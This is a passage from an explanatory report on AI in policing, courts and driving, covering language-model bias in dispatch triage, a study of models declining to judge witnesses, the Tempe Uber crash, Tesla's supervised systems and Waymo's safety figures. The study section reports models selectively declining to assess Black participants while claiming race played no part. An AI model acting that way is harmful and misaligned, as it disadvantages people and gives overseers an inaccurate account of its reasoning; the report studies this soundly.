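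Nearly all the bias was in ambiguous calls. The detail moved the priority by an average of 0.015 levels when the caller described violence in progress, and by 0.207 levels in the other calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument.

The description "Black man" had no clear effect in three of the five scenarios about race. In English, it raised the priority slightly when the man was behaving aggressively outside a bar, but lowered it by 0.22 levels when the caller had been followed home at night. That is equivalent to moving about one call in five down a level. Guey and colleagues point out that this contradicts the simple account that models exaggerate stereotypes, and suggest that training against racism may have overcorrected. The lower priority is still a harm, because a frightened caller might wait longer for help after describing the man accurately.

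These results are compatible with the dialect studies. The test mentioned race explicitly, and developers have worked hardest to reduce the bias that explicit mentions trigger. It did not test how models respond to a caller who speaks African American English. The results also varied by language. Effects of race were about half as large in Mandarin as in English, while effects of gender were about twice as large, so a finding of little racial bias in one language may not hold in another.

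The size of the effect also varied greatly among the 11 models. Averaged across all the scenarios, it was eight times as large in DeepSeek V3.2 as in Llama 4 Maverick. A police force's choice between two current models could therefore change the effect more than waiting for the next release would.

### When a model declines to judge

The dialect and dispatch tests forced the models to choose an answer. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, October 2026) examined what happens when a model can avoid judging a person. The study tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models in a guessing game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model had to work out which urn was in use from one chip it saw itself and a second whose colour another participant reported. The participant told the truth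 80% of the time, but the model did not know this and had to state how reliable it thought the report was.

Only the description of the participant varied. A stated reliability of 0.5 makes the participant's report worthless, because a report of red is equally likely from either urn. Arnold and colleagues treat an answer of 0.5 as declining to assess the person. The widest gap was in one model, which gave this answer in 46% of sessions when the participant was Black and in 9% when the participant was white. Yet when the models made an assessment, they rated Black participants as slightly more reliable.

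An audit that leaves out the refusals would therefore get the direction wrong. If π is the share of sessions in which the model declines and d is its average trust in the others, then

overall trust = (1 − π) × d + π × 0.5

Suppose that d is 0.80 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants. With the refusal rates above, overall trust is 0.66 for Black participants and 0.75 for white participants, so an audit that measured only d would miss this gap. An audit that measured only tone could also miss bias. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models wrote stereotyped content about African Americans in very positive language.

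When the models declined, they often output the justification that they had not taken race into account. This harm seems to come from the effort to prevent bias. Greater capability may not reduce it, because the gap grew when the models did more reasoning. Adding a warning that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the refusal rate. An instruction to ignore the description made the models decline most participants, including those who had no description.

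Telling the model after each round whether the report had been accurate worked better. In 12-round games with this feedback, the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. However, courts seldom find out so quickly or with such certainty whether a witness was telling the truth.

### In courts and police work

So far, language models have been used in practice for more modest tasks than deciding guilt. Guey and colleagues cite a 2025 US government report that some emergency call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls. They think staff shortages may be speeding this up, since about one in four dispatch posts was vacant between 2019 and 2022. Since 2024, Axon, which makes police body cameras, has sold a tool that uses a language model to draft police reports from the cameras' audio. In 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, quoted ChatGPT's answers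 in a ruling about an autistic child's medical costs. Komarla's drafting tool for defence lawyers is another example.

A model that drafts police reports could do harm without giving any opinion of the suspect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested tended to continue a text in standard English even when the text so far was in the dialect. A drafting tool with this tendency might change what a suspect said. For instance, "he been gone", with the stress on "been", means he left a long time ago, which could matter to an alibi. People make such mistakes too. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2019 study in which official court transcribers misrecorded testimony in the dialect often enough to distort the record.

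The hypothetical verdicts are a poor guide to what a model would do with a full case file, because a real file contains evidence and the dispatch study suggests that bias has little effect when the evidence is strong. Dialect would probably matter most when the evidence is weak and somebody has to decide whom to believe, as in some bail hearings or when an alibi has no other support. A court would also have to give the model far more authority than it has in these uses.

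Leaving the decision to people would not guarantee fairness either. Hofmann and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English. None of these studies compared models and judges on the same statements, so they don't show which is worse. But judges' prejudices vary, and a defendant can appeal to a different court. If many courts used the same model, the defendant could face the same prejudice in each one.

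The defendant would also struggle to prove it, because the file contains only one version of the statement and no mention of race. Before buying a system, a court or police force could test it with the matched guise method by running the same files with the statements in each dialect and comparing the number of refusals as well as the answers. Guey and colleagues have published their scenarios and code so that agencies can test candidate models in a similar way.

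The EU's AI Act classes systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, along with systems that prioritise emergency calls. The Act's postponed duty to examine training data for bias will therefore cover both. Even a careful provider could miss a prejudice against dialect if it checks only for explicit mentions of race.

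## Cars that a human driver must supervise

In supervised automation, a system does the task while a person must watch and step in when it fails. Several carmakers sell cars that work this way. Engineers class them as Level 2, which means that the car steers, brakes and accelerates but the driver must keep watching the road. The driver may have two seconds to catch a mistake, whereas a detective who doubts a face match can spend a day checking it.

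Uber intended its test car in Tempe to drive a mapped route without help. Until the car could do that, an employee sat in the driver's seat to catch its mistakes. On the night of 18 March 2018, neither the car nor the employee reacted in time to Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the car hit and killed her.

### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. It had the car's sensor logs and video from a camera that faced the operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

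| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The software treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | It still treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | It predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | The prediction alternated too |
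| 2.6 | Bicycle | It treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | It predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | It could no longer steer around her, and a one-second delay began |
| About 1 | Bicycle | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned to slow down gradually |
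| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not correctly predict her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

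Uber added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software delayed hard braking for a second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and at that speed the car travelled 63 feet before it ended. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

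The car had Volvo's own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre got broadly similar results with a dummy on a closed course.

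The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time.

Uber had made such inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. It rarely reviewed the video of its operators, yet in less than a year it had caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones. It had no safety division. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes.

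Uber soon corrected the software. It said the September 2018 version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The problem of relying on a human supervisor was much older and harder to correct.

### Why rare failures are hard to catch

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why people in Vasquez's position tend to fail. She was writing about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers cannot automate, such as dealing with breakdowns.

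Supervising an automated system requires people to keep watching and to take over suddenly, and they do both badly. Experiments had shown that even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and someone who has not been controlling the process must first work out what state it is in. Bainbridge concluded that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

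*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers. After a month, those whose car could both steer and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Only ten people drove that car, so the exact figure is uncertain.

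In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 occasions on which drivers switched off Autopilot on a highway. While Autopilot was on, the drivers' most frequent glances away from the road were down or towards the centre screen, for reasons unrelated to driving. Of these glances, 22% lasted more than two seconds. A car at 65 mph travels 190 feet in two seconds. Drivers may choose quiet moments to look away, so more long glances do not necessarily mean more crashes.

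A simple calculation shows how much inattention could matter. The distance between uncaught failures is the distance between all failures divided by the share that the driver misses. These figures are invented:

| System fails once every | Driver catches | One uncaught failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 99% | 10,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 50% | 20,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | None | 10,000 miles |

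The system in the second row fails a hundredth as often as the one in the first, but the car is only twice as safe. In this example the improvement cannot make the car less safe, because even if the driver caught none of the new system's failures, the car would be as safe as before. If the driver had caught 99.9% of the old system's failures, however, the old car would have gone 100,000 miles between uncaught failures, and the new car would be five times as dangerous. An improvement makes the car more dangerous whenever the share of failures that the driver misses grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

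Nobody has measured these catch rates well enough to apply the calculation to a real car. But it shows why a developer's figures for the software alone cannot establish how safe a supervised car is.

### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla has the longest public record of selling supervised automation. Its Autopilot, introduced in 2015, keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), a later and more capable system, also handles city streets, traffic lights and turns. Tesla now sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

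The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, began investigating Autopilot in 2021. By June 2022 it had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs. Fortune (2022) reported that many drivers did nothing to avoid a crash even though the car had warned them.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024). It identified at least 13 fatal crashes and concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for a product that let them do so much. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In 59 of the crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

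In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings. NHTSA then opened another investigation to find out whether the update had worked.

FSD has prompted investigations of its own, including one into a problem with poor visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that often comes before a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports nine incidents possibly linked to the problem, one of them fatal, and six more under review.

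NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the system can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver with enough time to respond. This matters a great deal for a supervised car because the driver can see fog but has no direct way to know that glare has blinded a particular camera. If the software cannot detect the problem either, the driver will get no warning. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

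In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott) reports that by December the investigation had grown to 62 complaints and covered 2.9 million vehicles. Many of the drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

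FSD is much more capable than Autopilot, but it is also used for harder driving. A driver using Autopilot on a highway mostly had to notice obstacles. A driver using FSD in a city must also notice when the car is about to misread a traffic light, possibly after it has handled hundreds of lights correctly.

People continue to die in crashes with these systems. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a New Jersey crash that killed a man in the path of an oncoming car. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published the following month, covers three more cases. Federal rules require a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, so "engaged" does not mean that the software caused it. The public records in both articles are redacted. Outsiders cannot calculate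 whether newer versions crash less often unless Tesla releases the software version in each crash and the miles driven on that version.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, and one for every 993,000 miles without it. It put the US average at one for every 702,000 miles. By these figures, drivers using Autopilot crash about one-ninth as often per mile as the average American driver.

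Critics have several reasons to doubt this. Tesla's cars are newer than average, and its drivers may differ from other drivers. Tesla also mainly counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, so an average that includes milder crashes will look worse by comparison. NHTSA found that only 18% of crashes reported to police set off an airbag.

Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't account for differences in road type. Suppose Autopilot made no difference to safety, and cars crashed once every 3 million miles on highways and once every 600,000 miles elsewhere. If drivers used Autopilot only on highways, they would still travel five times as far between crashes with it as without it. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages, and most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

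The figures also measure the software and the driver together. A driver who takes over just before a collision improves Autopilot's record, so that record is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone. None of this proves that Autopilot is dangerous, and a version of it could well be safer than ordinary driving. Tesla has the data to settle the question but has not published it in enough detail.

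### Who takes the blame

In 2019 prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. The following year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This happens because control has moved to the machine and its designers, but people still assign responsibility as if the operator had full control. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight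 447.

Some operators deserve blame, and Elish's argument doesn't require them to be innocent. Vasquez broke a clear rule and could probably have prevented the death. But Uber had removed the second operator, ignored its own video and designed the car to depend on the one operator who remained, and only Vasquez faced criminal punishment.

A civil jury divided the blame differently after a Tesla crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026) reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h (62 mph) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

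In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which it says overrode Autopilot. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

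The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award against Tesla, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Business groups fear the verdict could stifle new products, Kang reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (2026). A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for the actions of reckless drivers, according to Kang's *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026).

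The victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). If the verdict is upheld, carmakers will have a strong financial reason to design for the driver inattention they can expect, but if it is overturned, a warning to stay alert may protect them from much of the cost.

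Accidents like these also bear on what AI safety researchers should study. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues focused on accidents in which a system causes harm its designers did not intend, and proposed technical research on problems such as how a system can cope with situations unlike its training data. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Raji and Dobbe used real incidents to argue that this view is too narrow, because failures also depend on the people and organisations around a system.

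The Tempe crash supports their criticism. The software's inconsistent classification of Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle fits the narrow view, and correcting it would probably have saved her. But Uber intended the one-second delay and the disabling of the Volvo's automatic braking, and its decision to put only one person in the car was not a property of the software. Researchers who looked only for departures from the designers' intentions would have missed all three.

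### Would monitoring the driver be enough?

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator's eyes left the road for several seconds. Such a camera would almost certainly have caught Vasquez looking away. Tesla's early cars checked only for pressure on the steering wheel, and InsideEVs reports that an orange jammed into the wheel could defeat this check. Tesla has since added cameras that watch the driver.

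Driver monitoring can keep people's eyes on the road, but they may still crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track. The researchers explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected their own car to avoid it.

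If monitoring cut the share of failures that the driver misses from 50% to 28% in the earlier example, the car would go about 36,000 miles between uncaught failures instead of 20,000. That would be a worthwhile gain, but most of the hundredfold improvement in the software would still be lost. Companies may also relax the monitoring as their software improves. In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the newest version of FSD would let drivers text at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic.

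Removing the driver ends the vigilance problem, but it also means that nobody catches the failures the driver would have caught. In the example, the software would have to become 3.6 times as reliable to match the monitored car. It would also need a safe way to stop when it could not continue, because nobody would be ready to take over.

Another solution is to have the person drive and the software monitor, as with Volvo's emergency braking. The driver stays practised and occupied, and the software does not get worse at monitoring over a long drive, as a bored person does. Studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, found that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes. But this arrangement does not free the driver to do anything else, which is much of what people hope to get from a self-driving car. Companies that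 want to offer that freedom have to remove the human supervisor. Tesla began doing this commercially in Austin, Texas, in September 2026, with a car that has no steering wheel or pedals.

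## Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other US cities. Engineers class its cars as Level 4, meaning the software does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. When the software cannot interpret a situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant, an employee who can view live video from the car's cameras.

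In the late 2010s people feared that driverless cars would crash often, that they would fail to recognise pedestrians, as Uber's test car did in Tempe, and that they would have to choose whom to kill. Awad and colleagues (2018) studied this last problem in *The Moral Machine experiment*, an online game in which players decided which of two groups a car would kill when it could not spare both. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million such choices. They mostly spared humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied between regions.

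Driverless cars have rarely had to choose which person to harm. None of the failures described below came from such a choice, and a car that detects danger early can usually brake. A milder version of the problem arises on ordinary roads, because a car that gives a cyclist more room may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic. Better software can reduce both risks, but someone still has to decide how to divide the remaining risk.

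### How many miles would be enough?

It is hard to show that driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers, because human drivers rarely kill anyone. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this rate to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match it.

If deaths occur at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls below 5% once rn exceeds about 3. So after n miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Setting 3/n equal to the death rate for human drivers gives about 275 million miles. If one death occurs during those miles, the distance needed rises to about 435 million.

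Even then, the tests would only show that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 400 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

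In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, safety engineers questioned how much this matters in practice. One pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But Waymo drove only about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace the same distance would take more than 40 years. Another engineer argued that nobody would put a car on the road without strong evidence from earlier precautions, so the useful question is how much confidence the miles add.

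### Waymo's own figures

Injuries are common enough to test much sooner. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). For intersection crashes that set off an airbag, the reduction was 91% (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

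Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. These are its counts of crashes in which anybody was hurt, whoever was at fault:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
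| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82%. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. Front-to-rear crashes fell the least, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo researchers led the peer-reviewed study, and the company supplied the mileage data. But the crash counts come from federally required reports, and Waymo publishes the files others need to repeat its calculations.

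The choice of human benchmark is more open to dispute. Waymo compares its cars with all passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same areas, including those with drunk or distracted drivers. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which makes sense because busier districts tend to have more crashes. It also assumes that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

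Human drivers also have older cars on average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that tested whether this explains the difference. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety equipment, so the age of the cars explains very little.

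### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurer-funded group that studied automatic braking, has done the most thorough outside comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. In a preprint, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The test is subjective, but it prevents scraped bumpers that human drivers would never have reported from counting against the driverless cars.

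The final count was 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (60% to 75%). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

Teoh and colleagues calculated an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although the two methods count these crashes quite differently. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.49 for Teoh and colleagues, but Waymo also counts far more of its own crashes as causing injury. Since such different methods gave similar reductions, the result is unlikely to be due to the peculiarities of either one.

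The independent data are too sparse to confirm the figures for people outside cars. Waymo had only three reportable crashes with cyclists, which is 19% more than human drivers would have had. The confidence interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many, so Waymo's record with cyclists could be much better than that of human drivers, the same, or worse. Even a 62% reduction would be smaller than the 86% that Waymo reports, although Waymo's figure counts only crashes with injuries and covers a much longer distance.

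Empty cars complicate the injury figures, since a taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless and human-driven cars that were severe enough to come to police attention. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with people in them, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. Empty cars can't explain the fall in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, which Waymo also puts at 82%.

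This evidence is mainly about Waymo. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot work out how often their cars crash. Jang avoided this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rate. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The study covered every operator, but Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), an earlier comparison in San Francisco, reported that Waymo's rival Cruise had more crashes per mile than Waymo.

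### What is known about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. This is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, who have 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles in the same cities. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had only about 1.1 on average, and a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo's cars have now driven 271.3 million miles, very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but not without deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but crash rates include every vehicle involved.

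Up to June 2026, Waymo counted three crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, against about 58 expected, a 95% reduction with a confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99%. At most three of those crashes were fatal. At the human rate in the IIHS study, about six fatal crashes would have happened over the same distance, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately. The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both, but it doesn't show by how much deaths fell.

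The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for its safety to be measured, and Waymo's main cities get little or no snow. Judging the safety of a later system that drives at 70 mph or through a blizzard will require separate evidence.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, as it was programmed to do in such cases, and dragged her about 20 feet.

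Cruise, which General Motors owned, told regulators about the crash but did not properly disclose the dragging. The next day its staff tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection, but nobody described the part the officials might have missed. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis the same year.

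Cruise corrected the software fault within weeks by changing how its cars responded after a collision. Its lack of candor was harder to correct, and better software would not have changed that. A company with better software would have fewer crashes to hide, but regulators and researchers would still depend on what the company tells them.

Operators' written accounts of crashes can mislead by emphasis even when they are honest. Jang had a language model read these accounts and decide which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact implied that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached that answer in only seven of them. Jang therefore relied on the contact records. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

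### School buses

In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases. In one of them, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo said nobody was hurt.

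*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that it had designed the software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After detecting a school bus and stopping for it, a car could drive on because the software classified the car as blocking the bus. The fault lay in how the software ranked stopping for the bus against staying out of its way, so better vision would not have helped.

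A software release on 20 August introduced the fault. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November, then filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. Its chief safety officer said the update had made the cars better than human drivers at this task, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. This suggests that human drivers often break the rule too, although nobody has published a comparison of the rates.

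In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the known violations happened after the update, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### One fault in every car

Cars that run the same software release share its faults, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes, and the collisions led to the company's first recall. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counts the school bus recall as the fourth in two years.

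Cars can also fail together because they depend on the same people. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software can treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late, and stalled taxis blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. Floods later stopped Waymo's Atlanta service too, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

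Shared software also has an advantage, because one update can correct a fault in every car overnight, whereas no one can retrain all of a city's drivers. But the company first has to notice the fault, and average crash rates may not reveal it. The school bus fault, for example, caused no reported collisions, so it did not appear in Waymo's injury figures.

Each new release also makes past miles less reliable as evidence of future safety. In 2025 Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, or roughly 25 million between the August release and the completed update. Even if nobody died in that time, we could only conclude from the 3/n rule that those versions killed fewer than 12 people per 100 million miles, which is 11 times the human rate. Waymo mostly combines data from all its releases when it compares itself with human drivers, and relies on testing before release to show that each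 new version is safe.

A larger fleet gives each fault more exposure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents with injury or property damage involving automated vehicles in the US in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Waymo's mileage roughly tripled between those years, so the rise does not mean that driving became more dangerous. (The reporting rules also changed in June 2025, so the counts are not strictly comparable.)

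### Performance as a legal standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act also requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers".

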